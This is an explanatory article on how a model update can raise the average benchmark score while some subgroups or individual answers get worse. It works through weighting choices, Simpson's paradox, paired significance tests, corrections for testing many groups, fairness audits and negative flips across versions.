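# When a model's average score rises and some of its users do worse

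## How can an average improve while some users are left worse off?

To judge a new version of an AI model, developers usually run it and its predecessor through a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and compare their aggregate scores. An aggregate score is a single number that averages results over all the questions or all the users. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on how to combine test results, describes ranking models by the arithmetic mean of their scores as the prevailing approach. The mean can rise from one version to the next while results get worse for a subgroup, a set of users or questions that share a trait, such as a language or a medical condition.

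Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports on a study of models that diagnose illness from chest X-rays. Models that had improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

### The arithmetic

Divide the users into groups so that everyone belongs to exactly one. Write w for a group's share of the total and s for its score. The aggregate score S is then

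S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where the shares w add up to 1.

If the shares stay the same from one version to the next, the change in the aggregate is the same sum with each group's change, Δs, in place of its score:

ΔS = w₁Δs₁ + w₂Δs₂ + … + wₖΔsₖ.

Now take just two groups. A fraction p of users loses b points, and everyone else gains a points. The aggregate changes by (1 − p)a − pb, so it rises whenever

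b < a(1 − p)/p.

If 95% of users gain 3 points and 5% lose 20, the average rises by 1.85 points, because the majority adds 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and the minority subtracts 0.05 × 20 = 1. The average would still rise if the minority lost any amount below 57 points. If the minority is only 1% of users, a 1-point gain for everyone else outweighs any loss below 99 points, which is nearly the whole of a 100-point scale.

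A higher average doesn't show whether every group of users improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an average accuracy of 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, up from 93.6% for Claude Fable 5. It reports only the average for this test. If every language counts equally, the changes across the 42 languages add up to a gain of 16.8 points. One language could have lost 10 points if the other 41 gained about two thirds of a point each. Nothing in the card suggests that this happened, but a reader can't rule it out from the average alone.

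Averaging also involves a value judgement, that a one-point gain for each of twenty people fully compensates for one person's loss of twenty points. *Beyond Arrow* uses a phrase from earlier work for this, "unspoken utilitarian principles". Someone may well accept the trade, but choosing a mean builds it in without discussion.

### A gap and a loss are different findings

A performance gap is the difference between two subgroups' results under the same version of a model. A subgroup regression is an absolute fall in one subgroup's results from the old version to the new one. People often confuse the two, so the invented numbers below show the difference. The majority makes up 95% of users in every row.

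| | Majority | Minority | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 60 | 20 | 79.00 |
| New version, persistent gap | 83 | 63 | 20 | 82.00 |
| New version, widening gap | 83 | 61 | 22 | 81.90 |
| New version, subgroup regression | 83 | 40 | 43 | 80.85 |
| New version, everyone loses | 72 | 58 | 14 | 71.30 |

In the widening-gap case, the minority does better than it did before the update. It gains less than the majority, which may be unfair, but nobody who switched versions gets a worse product. In the subgroup-regression case, the minority loses a third of its former score. The overall averages differ by about one point, but the minority's scores differ by 21.

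In the bottom row, the gap shrinks while both groups do worse, so anyone who tracks only the gap would miss the loss. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) documents this for threshold optimization, a method that adjusts the cut-off at which a model's output counts as a "yes" to even out results between groups. The method met its fairness target, but overall accuracy fell by 13.3 points. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for whichever subgroup the model serves worst, fell by the same amount when the researchers defined subgroups by race and sex together. The study also found that in 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed a race or sex gap, something got worse among the combined groups. That figure deserves less weight, because the paper attributes most of it to groups with nearly equal accuracy changing places from run to run.

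Published figures sometimes show that a gap widened without showing that any group did worse. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists test scores in 14 languages as a percentage of the same model's English score. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4, both 2025 models, the mean of the 14 percentages rises from 93.9 to 94.1, while Swahili falls from 89.2 to 87.1. Swahili accuracy may still have risen, because these percentages also depend on the English score. If English accuracy rose by more than about 2.4% of its earlier value, then Swahili accuracy rose too. The figures do show that Swahili fell further behind English, and that Yoruba had the lowest score of the 14 languages under each of the five models listed.

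Scores can also fall in larger languages while rising in smaller ones. MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, a trade-press account of results that OpenAI published for its GPT-5 models, compares the GPT-5-thinking variant with the company's earlier o3. The newer model did slightly worse in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and marginally better in eight languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Differences this small may be sampling error, the chance variation from testing on a limited number of questions.

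### Who sets the weights

The shares in the formula sometimes reflect the real world, but on a benchmark they depend on how many questions of each kind its makers happened to collect. For example, a test might have 900 questions in English and 100 in Swahili. If a new version of the model gains 2 points in English and loses 5 in Swahili, its average over all questions rises by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 points.

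The usual alternative is to average within each language first and then across languages. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a benchmark for questions whose evidence is spread over several languages, defines its main score in this way. With L languages and a mean score m for each, the result is

(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L)/L.

On the imaginary test this gives (2 − 5)/2, a fall of 1.5 points. The model's answers are the same in both calculations, but the update now counts as a decline instead of an improvement.

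*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) covers the range between these two averages by weighting each language in proportion to n^τ, where n is its number of speakers and τ is a number from 0 to 1. Every speaker counts equally when τ is 1, and every language counts equally when τ is 0. Suppose that English had nine times as many speakers as Swahili in the example above. At τ = 0.5, English would get three times the weight of Swahili, and the update would still raise the average by 0.25 points. Below a τ of about 0.42, the update would lower the average.

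When Blasi and colleagues applied their measure to published results, most of the six language tasks they studied scored substantially higher when languages were weighted by number of speakers than when every language counted equally. This was partly because many languages were missing from the benchmarks. The established ones for question answering covered at most 17 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages. The weighting also affects which languages a developer would improve next. If speakers are the unit, the largest gains come from Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and other populous languages that existing technology already serves fairly well, whereas a strong emphasis on counting languages equally gives priority to small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri. Blasi and colleagues also caution that a score may not translate evenly into usefulness and that speakers of one language may not all benefit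 equally, a caution that applies to every average in this field.

Weighting languages equally does not solve the problem. In an average over 91 languages, each counts for about 1.1% of the total, so a small gain in the other 90 can offset a large drop in one. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of average, with questions from local exams and licence tests in 91 languages. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average, 79.7%, but another model scored higher in 36 of the languages, and in 8 of those the difference was statistically significant. This result is not evidence of a regression, because it compares rival models rather than two versions of one model. But someone who switches to the model with the best average may get worse answers in their own language.

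A single score for Spanish can hide differences between countries, just as a single score for all languages can hide the difference between Spanish and Swahili. Romanou and colleagues also measured how much models gain when a question about local facts is in Spanish instead of English. The gain was larger than the Spanish average for questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and smaller for questions about Panama and Uruguay.

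### When the test mix changes

The discussion so far has assumed that each group's share of users stays the same between versions. If the shares change, the average can rise even when every group's score falls.

Suppose that version 1 scores 90% on an easy group of questions and 60% on a hard group. Each group makes up half of the test, so the aggregate is 75%. Version 2 scores worse on both groups, with 88% and 55%. But its test draws 90% of its questions from the easy group, so its aggregate is 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 55 = 84.7%, which is 9.7 points higher than version 1's.

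Version 2 does worse than version 1 when the mix is held fixed. On the old half-and-half test, version 2 would have scored 71.5%, a drop of 3.5 points. On the new test, version 1 would have scored 87%. By this second comparison, the easier mix adds 12 points to the apparent gain and the change of model takes away 2.3.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) reproduces his figures for 52 patients. Half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated ones, so the treatment looked useless. But 61% of men recovered with treatment compared with 57% without it, and 44% of women recovered with treatment compared with 40% without it. Women recovered less often than men with or without treatment. They made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated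 ones, which lowered the treated group's overall recovery rate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a condition that rules out the reversal. If each group makes up the same share of both sides of the comparison, a loss in every group must lower the total. So a developer who tests both versions on the same questions avoids Simpson's paradox. The average can still rise while a minority does worse, as in the earlier case of 95% and 5%, where the mix stayed the same and the majority gained.

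Keeping the mix fixed is harder with live users. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca, Kohavi and colleagues, 2009) draws on numerous experiments at Microsoft and warns that a gradual roll-out can easily make the worse version look better. Suppose a new version goes to 100 of 1,000 users on a weekday and to 500 of 1,000 on a Saturday, when requests are easier. The old version succeeds 60% of the time on the weekday and 80% on the Saturday, while the new one succeeds 58% and 78% of the time. Over both days combined, the new version has the higher success rate, 74.7% against 67.1%, because most of its traffic came on the Saturday.

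It is hard to say how common such reversals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which reversals occurred at most about 3% of the time in randomly generated data. However, data from a staged roll-out are not random, so the low rate offers little reassurance there.

Some authors use the name more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies it to language models trained against one kind of social bias. Pooled results showed no harm to other attributes, but results on the ambiguous questions got significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. If the researchers used the same questions before and after training, the mix of contexts stayed constant, and better results in one context offset the losses in another. This can happen in any weighted average, and a fixed test set would not have prevented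 it.

### Rewards are averages too

The same sum appears in the training of chat models, which has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In post-training, developers use example answers and rewards to turn this text predictor into an assistant. A reward is a score for an answer, such as a prediction of how highly a human would rate it. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards, adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

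What this procedure raises is the expected reward, which is the average over the training prompts and over the answers the model might give to them. Group the prompts by the kind of user they represent, and the expected reward J is

J = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where w is now a group's share of the prompts and r is the mean reward on them. The condition from the two-group case carries over unchanged. Training can raise J while it lowers the reward for a group that supplies few of the prompts.

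An average can improve while some users are left worse off partly because people prefer different answers. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes in 116 languages from Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. Arena condenses the votes into one score per model, chosen so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. Roughly two thirds or more of the decisive votes cancelled out, each matched by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This alone is weak evidence that preferences differ, because Arena tends to pair models of similar strength. Stronger evidence is that votes agreed far more within a language than across all languages. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last of 52 among voters in Afro-Asiatic languages,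 the family that includes Arabic and Hausa. That exact position may not be reliable, because rankings for a single language family can rest on few votes.

### Which groups to look at

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for each subgroup. *Basics of Disaggregated Analysis*, the guide to the model-comparison tool Responsible AI Tracker, recommends it particularly for updates, because a change that raises overall accuracy can introduce failures for some groups. The guide gives examples of both demographic and contextual groups. Demographic groups are based on ethnicity, gender, age or education, and a loan-approval model can be checked for whether it works equally well across them. Contextual groups are based on situations, such as darkness or snow, in which a self-driving car's recognition system may fail. A person belongs to a contextual group only while the situation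 lasts. Subgroups can also be linguistic, made up of people who share a language or dialect.

These groups overlap, but the formula for S only works for groups that don't. To look at race and sex together, an analyst has to split the users into every combination of the two, which soon leaves very few people in each. The finest possible split is by single question. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared GPT versions this way. In the six comparisons where the total score improved, performance reliably fell on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions.

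Some groups have no label in the data, so nobody thinks to report on them. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used software to search medical images for such groups. In a test on enlarged hearts, one group it found had an accuracy gap of 26 points. Among the groups defined by patient records, Black patients had the largest disparity, with accuracy 3 points below average.

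## How is a loss in one group measured, and when is it only noise?

To find out whether an update harmed a group, a developer has to score that group separately under the old and new versions, then estimate how much the two scores could differ by chance alone. The best-known example of separate scoring is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The photographs were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

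Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but the programs misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits and at least 61% of the errors. Overall accuracy on older test sets would have hidden much of this disparity. In one US government benchmark that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If each group's error rate had stayed the same on that benchmark, IBM's program would have had an overall accuracy of about 95% instead of 87.9%.

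*Gender Shades* found gaps in a single version of each program and did not compare versions. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) then proposed a reporting standard in which every released model comes with a short document, or card, that gives its results by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and race. The card should also explain how the model differs from earlier versions, but the list of suggested contents has no entry for how each group's results changed. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing, describes subgroup results in model cards as recommended but not required. It proposes a "fairness card" that would require them and add comparisons across versions.

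*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of study that compare a system's performance across groups. Exploratory evaluations look for possible problems, while confirmatory ones start from a stated hypothesis and aim for conclusive evidence. According to the paper, most of the famous studies are exploratory. A developer who suspects that an update hurt older users and wants a reliable answer needs a confirmatory evaluation.

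### Setting up the comparison

The developer should choose the groups before seeing any results. Somebody then has to decide who belongs to each group, and Barocas and colleagues warn that guessing a person's race or gender from appearance can be wrong and imposes a label on them. Wrong labels also make a group's loss look smaller. If a group lost 10 points while everyone else gained 2, and a fifth of the people labelled as members don't belong to it, the measured loss is only 7.6 points.

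The choice of metric affects which losses a study finds. A door-entry system that recognises faces can lock out employees or let in strangers, and a study that counts only one kind of mistake will miss a loss in the other. Scores close to 100% can also make a loss look small. If the rate of wrongful lockouts doubles from 1% to 2%, the score falls by only one point.

The test data must include enough people from every group. Existing data sets often have too few people from rare or combined groups, so a conclusive study may need newly collected data, which is the most expensive kind. Other differences between groups can also distort a comparison between them. The US standards agency NIST found that face-recognition systems missed more true matches for Asian people than for Black or white people. Barocas and colleagues note that this may have happened because the time between paired photographs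 differed between the groups. Comparing two versions of a model on the same group avoids this problem if both are tested on the same photographs.

The developer runs both versions on the same items, with the same prompts and scoring. Rerunning the old version is safer than reusing its published score. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that the same model can give different answers depending on the hardware, the software and even the batch of requests processed together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. No group can really have lost anything in that comparison, so any apparent loss shows how much noise the procedure produces.

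### How many questions a group needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from all the questions someone could have asked. Another draw would have given a different score, and the standard error measures how much the score typically varies between draws. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A group that scores 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%.

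Suppose that a group's true score falls from 80% to 75%, and that each version answers its own separate sample of questions. Researchers often plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing changed. The number of questions per version is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²,

where the 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. This works out as 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090. A fall half as large, from 80% to 77.5%, takes about 4,190 questions per version. If the group supplies 1% of a benchmark, even the 5-point fall would require a benchmark of 109,000 questions.

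Far fewer questions are usually enough if both versions answer the same ones. An unlucky draw of hard questions then lowers both scores and hardly affects the difference. Kübler and colleagues build on McNemar's 1947 test for such paired data. Only the questions that exactly one version gets right count in this test. The old version alone gets b of them right, and the new version alone gets c right. If the versions are equally accurate, each of these questions is like the toss of a fair coin, so b should be about half of b + c. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses.

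In a hypothetical group with 400 questions, the old version gets 320 right (80%) and the new one gets 304 right (76%). On 28 questions only the old version is right, and on 12 only the new one is. A fair coin tossed 40 times comes up heads at least 28 times only 0.8% of the time, so the fall is probably real. Someone who has only the two totals and treats them as separate samples gets a p-value of about 9% and may well dismiss the same fall as noise.

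The formula for the number of paired questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − d²) / d²,

where f is the share of questions on which the versions disagree and d is the size of the fall. If they disagree on 10% of the questions, a 5-point fall takes about 306 questions instead of 1,090. With 20% disagreement it takes about 619. If the two versions' mistakes had nothing to do with each other, they would disagree on 35% of the questions and pairing would save nothing.

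Kübler and colleagues studied models compressed to make them faster, which typically disagree with the originals around 10% of the time. They calculate that ignoring the pairing in such a case overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. A retrained model may disagree with its predecessor more often than a compressed copy does, and pairing would then help less.

These formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage or translating the same problem into several languages. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. The test was therefore as informative as roughly 1,030 independent questions. Similarly, 400 questions from 20 patients give much less information about a medical condition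 than 400 questions from 400 patients. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Chat models also vary their answers to the same question, which adds noise that repeated sampling can reduce.

With enough questions, a test will detect losses too small to matter. Kübler and colleagues could attribute an accuracy drop of just 0.3% to real degradation. A developer therefore has to decide in advance how large a loss has to be to matter, especially if the result could block a release.

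### Testing many groups at once

A developer who tests 20 groups at the 5% level will probably find a "loss" even if the update changed nothing. Each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false alarm, so if the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 avoid one is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. That leaves a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With 42 groups, the number of languages in the knowledge test described earlier, that chance would be 88%. Real tests are rarely independent, because groups overlap or answer translations of the same questions. False alarms then tend to cluster, so fewer evaluations have any, but the affected ones have more of them.

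The group with the worst result also tends to look worse than it is. Suppose two model versions have the same true accuracy for each of 20 groups, each group has 100 questions, and the versions disagree on 10% of them. The standard error of each group's change is about 3 points, and the group with the worst result will on average appear to have lost about 6 points.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 groups is then tested at a threshold of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Such corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, reanalyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not significant after correction.

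This requires a larger sample. With 10% disagreement, detecting the 5-point fall now takes about 580 questions per group instead of 306. It can take fewer questions to test all the groups on one set and then retest only the suspicious ones. The retest needs new questions because bad luck on the first set is part of why those groups looked suspicious.

A result that is not significant doesn't show that a group is safe. If a group has 100 questions and the two models disagree on 10% of them, a fall must be about 9 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, even without a correction for multiple tests. A rare language or an unusual medical condition may have fewer than 100 questions.

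### Borrowing data for tiny groups

Six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands make 36 combined groups, and some may contain only a few people. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that improves the estimate for each group by using data from related groups.

SureMap is a compromise between two simple approaches. A naive estimate uses only the group's own data, so it is right on average but very noisy for a small group. A pooled estimate gives every group the overall average, which is stable but wrong wherever groups really differ. SureMap models each group's error rate as the sum of a part that everyone shares, a part for each trait and a part specific to the group's combination of traits. If the data include few women over 64, the estimate for them also draws on data from younger women and from men over 64. SureMap estimates from the data how much each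 part varies, and it relies more on a group's own results when there are more of them.

A simplified version with a single average shows how this works:

estimate = m + k(y − m), with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

Here y is the group's own result, m is the average the method pulls it towards, and n is the number of test items. σ² is the variance of the result on a single item, and τ² is the variance of the true results across groups. As n grows, k approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the group's own result.

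Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by drawing small samples from large data sets and comparing its estimates with results on the full data. On hospital records and census data, it was significantly more accurate than all the alternatives they tried, and small groups benefited most. On speech recordings, it did about as well as an older method of the same family. They also built a version for organisations that use the same model and share summary results. In a test with census data from 50 US states and territories, this version typically had half the error of the naive estimate.

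Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that pulling estimates towards the average biases them towards less disparity, which could make a model look fairer than it is. They designed the method to assess one model, but the same bias would appear if someone used it to measure changes between versions. Suppose users gain 3 points on average, while a group with 20 test questions shows a 20-point loss. If σ² is 0.10 and τ is 5 points, then k is one third and the estimated loss is only 4.7 points. With 200 questions, it would be about 16 points.

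The estimate of 4.7 may be sensible, because most groups with such an extreme result in 20 questions have had some bad luck. But borrowing does the most harm when an update badly hurts one small group and helps everyone else. Khodak and colleagues advise readers to look at confidence intervals as well as the estimates. A report comparing versions should also include the group's raw change.

### Audits that measure the gap

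Fairness audits often check whether an update narrowed the gap between two groups. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examines how far such audits can be trusted. In its design, the initial model stays frozen while a copy is updated. In each reporting period, both models classify the same newly labelled cases, which were not used in training or in deciding whether to update. Both are therefore tested on the same population, even if it changes over time, so the audit compares updating the model with leaving it alone.

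Their main measure starts from the true-positive rate, the share of real cases that a model catches. In each period they take the size of the gap between the two groups, regardless of which group is ahead, and subtract the frozen model's gap from the updated model's. They then average over the T periods:

D = (100/T) × Σ (|gap of updated model| − |gap of frozen model|).

D is in percentage points, and a negative value means that updating narrowed the gap. They calculate a separate D for false positives.

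Ceross and Zhu used simulations, so they could work out the true value of D and check how often a 95% confidence interval contained it. They built the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing cases at random from the audit data thousands of times and recalculating D each time. A percentile interval covers the middle 95% of the recalculated values. A basic interval flips the percentile interval around the original estimate, so if the percentile interval runs from 1 point below the estimate to 3 points above, the basic interval runs from 3 points below to 1 point above.

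They ran 2,000 audits of 20 update histories, with 1,250 cases in each of ten periods. An audit reached a conclusion if its interval lay entirely above 0.5 points, below −0.5 points, or between the two.

| | Percentile intervals | Basic intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true value | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| No conclusion | 1,919 | 1,581 |

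The data, the estimates and the widths of the intervals were the same in both columns. Basic intervals produced many more correct conclusions, but they also raised the share of conclusions that were wrong from 3.7% to 10.3%. Thirteen of the 43 errors were false reports that the gap had narrowed by more than half a point, which might lead an organisation to stop looking for a problem.

These figures come from one selected setting with simple statistical models, so they don't give an error rate for chatbot audits or show that percentile intervals are always better. Across the wider set of simulations at this audit size, basic intervals contained the true value less often than percentile intervals in 229 of 299 comparisons and more often in 19.

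Measuring the gap without regard to which group is ahead also creates a bias. If two groups have the same true rate, chance will usually put one of them slightly ahead in a sample, so the measured gap is above zero on average. Ceross and Zhu give an example in which the frozen model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. The audit overstates the frozen model's gap, so the average estimate of the increase is only 3.05 points. Auditing ten periods instead of one makes the estimates less scattered but leaves their average at 3.05.

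A group's own change avoids this bias because it is the difference between the group's rates under the two models. Ceross and Zhu recommend reporting it alongside the gap between groups, which can shrink because the better-off group got worse. In their example with US census records on employment, updating the model narrowed the gap in false positives between Black and white people by 0.69 points, but the false-positive rate for Black people was 0.56 points higher than under the frozen model. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represents, the gap widened by 0.53 points instead, although every prediction stayed the same.

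### Unequal scores and biased samples

Even a gap that is certainly real may not show that a model is unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even a model that predicts each person's risk as well as the available information allows will generally score differently across groups if the groups differ in their mix of cases.

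Suppose every patient in group A has either a 5% or a 95% risk of an illness, and every patient in group B has either a 40% or a 60% risk. A model given these exact risks will be right about 95% of group A and only 60% of group B. Better information about group B might narrow the gap. Without it, the only way to make the scores equal is to make the predictions for group A worse.

To detect such cases, Pfohl and colleagues also suggest reweighting the whole population to match the group's mix of cases, then comparing its score with the group's. If the difference disappears, the mix explains it. They caution that a badly fitted model can also pass this check, so passing does not show that the model serves the group as well as it could.

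A second concern is selection bias, which arises when the people in the data differ systematically from the people the model will serve. Hospital records, for instance, may include only patients a doctor referred for a scan. If both the illness and a patient's group affect who gets referred, even a model that predicts perfectly within the records can be wrong about the wider population. The records alone can't reveal this, so the analyst has to know or assume something about how patients came to be in them.

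The difference in difficulty matters much less when a developer compares a group's scores before and after an update. Group B's cases are hard for both versions, so their difficulty cannot explain why the group's score fell. It can still affect the size of the fall, because a small change in a model's predictions will reverse more decisions in a group with many borderline cases. A larger loss there does not necessarily mean that the developer took less care with that group when updating the model.

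Selection bias remains a problem even when both versions are tested on the same examples. For example, a new speech recogniser might gain 2 points on clear recordings and lose 10 on noisy ones. If 90% of a group's test recordings are clear, the group appears to gain 0.8 points, but it loses 4 points in daily use if half of its members' everyday recordings are noisy.

Choosing test questions based on how the old version performed can also distort the comparison. Suppose a developer collects questions from conversations with the old version that users rated highly. The old version did well in those conversations partly by luck, so a new version of equal quality will seem worse. Questions taken from complaints make the new version look better than it is.

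The choice of metric can also make an improvement look like a loss. In most of the settings that Pfohl and colleagues simulated, a model's estimated probabilities improved for every group when it could use group membership. But the share of real cases it caught often rose while the share of healthy people it cleared fell, or the other way round. A developer who tracked only one of these shares could have recorded a loss for a group whose predictions had improved overall. Whether the group's members are worse off depends on how much a missed illness harms them compared with a false alarm.

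## How many single answers get worse when a model is upgraded?

Researchers call a question a negative flip if the old version of a model answered it correctly and the new version gets it wrong. A positive flip goes the other way. These are the two counts in McNemar's test, b and c, and the change in accuracy depends only on the difference between them:

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of questions.

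On a test of 1,000 questions, a 2-point gain can come from 20 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 150 positive flips and 130 negative ones. In the second case, the new model gets 130 questions wrong that the old model got right.

### Updates that undo what users have learned

A newly wrong answer can do more harm than one that was always wrong, because people learn where they can trust a system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a 95% accurate program to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a 98% accurate version that makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it.

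They tested the idea with a game in which paid online workers sorted objects with the help of an AI. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would break even. To earn money, workers had to learn which kinds of objects it got wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than workers who kept the old, less accurate AI.

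Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, counted negative flips in image recognition. They compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong without changing the average. Moving from a small network to a larger one cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9% but still produced negative flips on 4.9% of images, so positive flips must have come to about 9.2%.

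Ordinary training rewards correct answers without regard to which ones the old version already got right, so it does nothing to prevent the new version from getting some of those wrong. Methods such as *MUSCLE* (2024) and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) can reduce the number of these flips.

### ChatGPT's drift

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changes in a chat model, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. On US medical licensing questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Negative flips (right answers that became wrong) exceeded positive flips (wrong answers that became right) by 4.2% of the questions. Together they made up at most 12.2%, so negative flips were between 4.2% and 8.2% of the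 questions. On visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about 2 points but failed some puzzles it had solved in March.

Their most famous and most disputed result came from the first version of the study, in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that this test contained only primes. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a loss of ability. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), who wrote the critique, found no evidence that the model had lost any capability.

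Chen and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%, so the March version was doing more than guessing. But most of its advantage came from working step by step when the prompt asked for it. Without that instruction, it scored 59.6%. The June version mostly ignored the instruction, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. So the critics may be right that the ability was still there, but anyone who kept using the same prompt got worse answers.

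Models have continued to change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports widespread undisclosed changes, based on hourly checks of 189 access points from ten providers over more than four months. The checks can't show whether a change made the answers better or worse. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that a published evaluation may describe a different model from the one customers are using.

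### Fifty runs per question

A chat model's answers vary from run to run, so flips can appear without any update. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, two runs of the same version will produce a negative flip (right the first time, wrong the second) in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions differed between March and June, but 2.8% to 7.0% differed when they ran one version twice.

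To reduce this noise, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked small open models each question ten times. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, comparing one answer per question from each model missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the questions it flagged had not reliably changed.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 questions 50 times each. The questions came from three public benchmarks: 500 from SuperGPQA, which tests graduate-level knowledge; 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems; and 300 from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They used the same settings for all three models and collected 135,000 answers in July and August 2026.

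For each question and each pair of models, they compared the two counts of correct answers out of 50 with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least that large if both models were equally likely to be right. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false findings among the flagged questions to 5%. The procedure ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k whose p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/m. Every question up to that rank counts as significant. If 70 of 500 questions pass, the cut-off is 0.007, compared with 0.0001 under the Bonferroni correction. They also required a change of at least 20 percentage points, or 10 answers out of 50.

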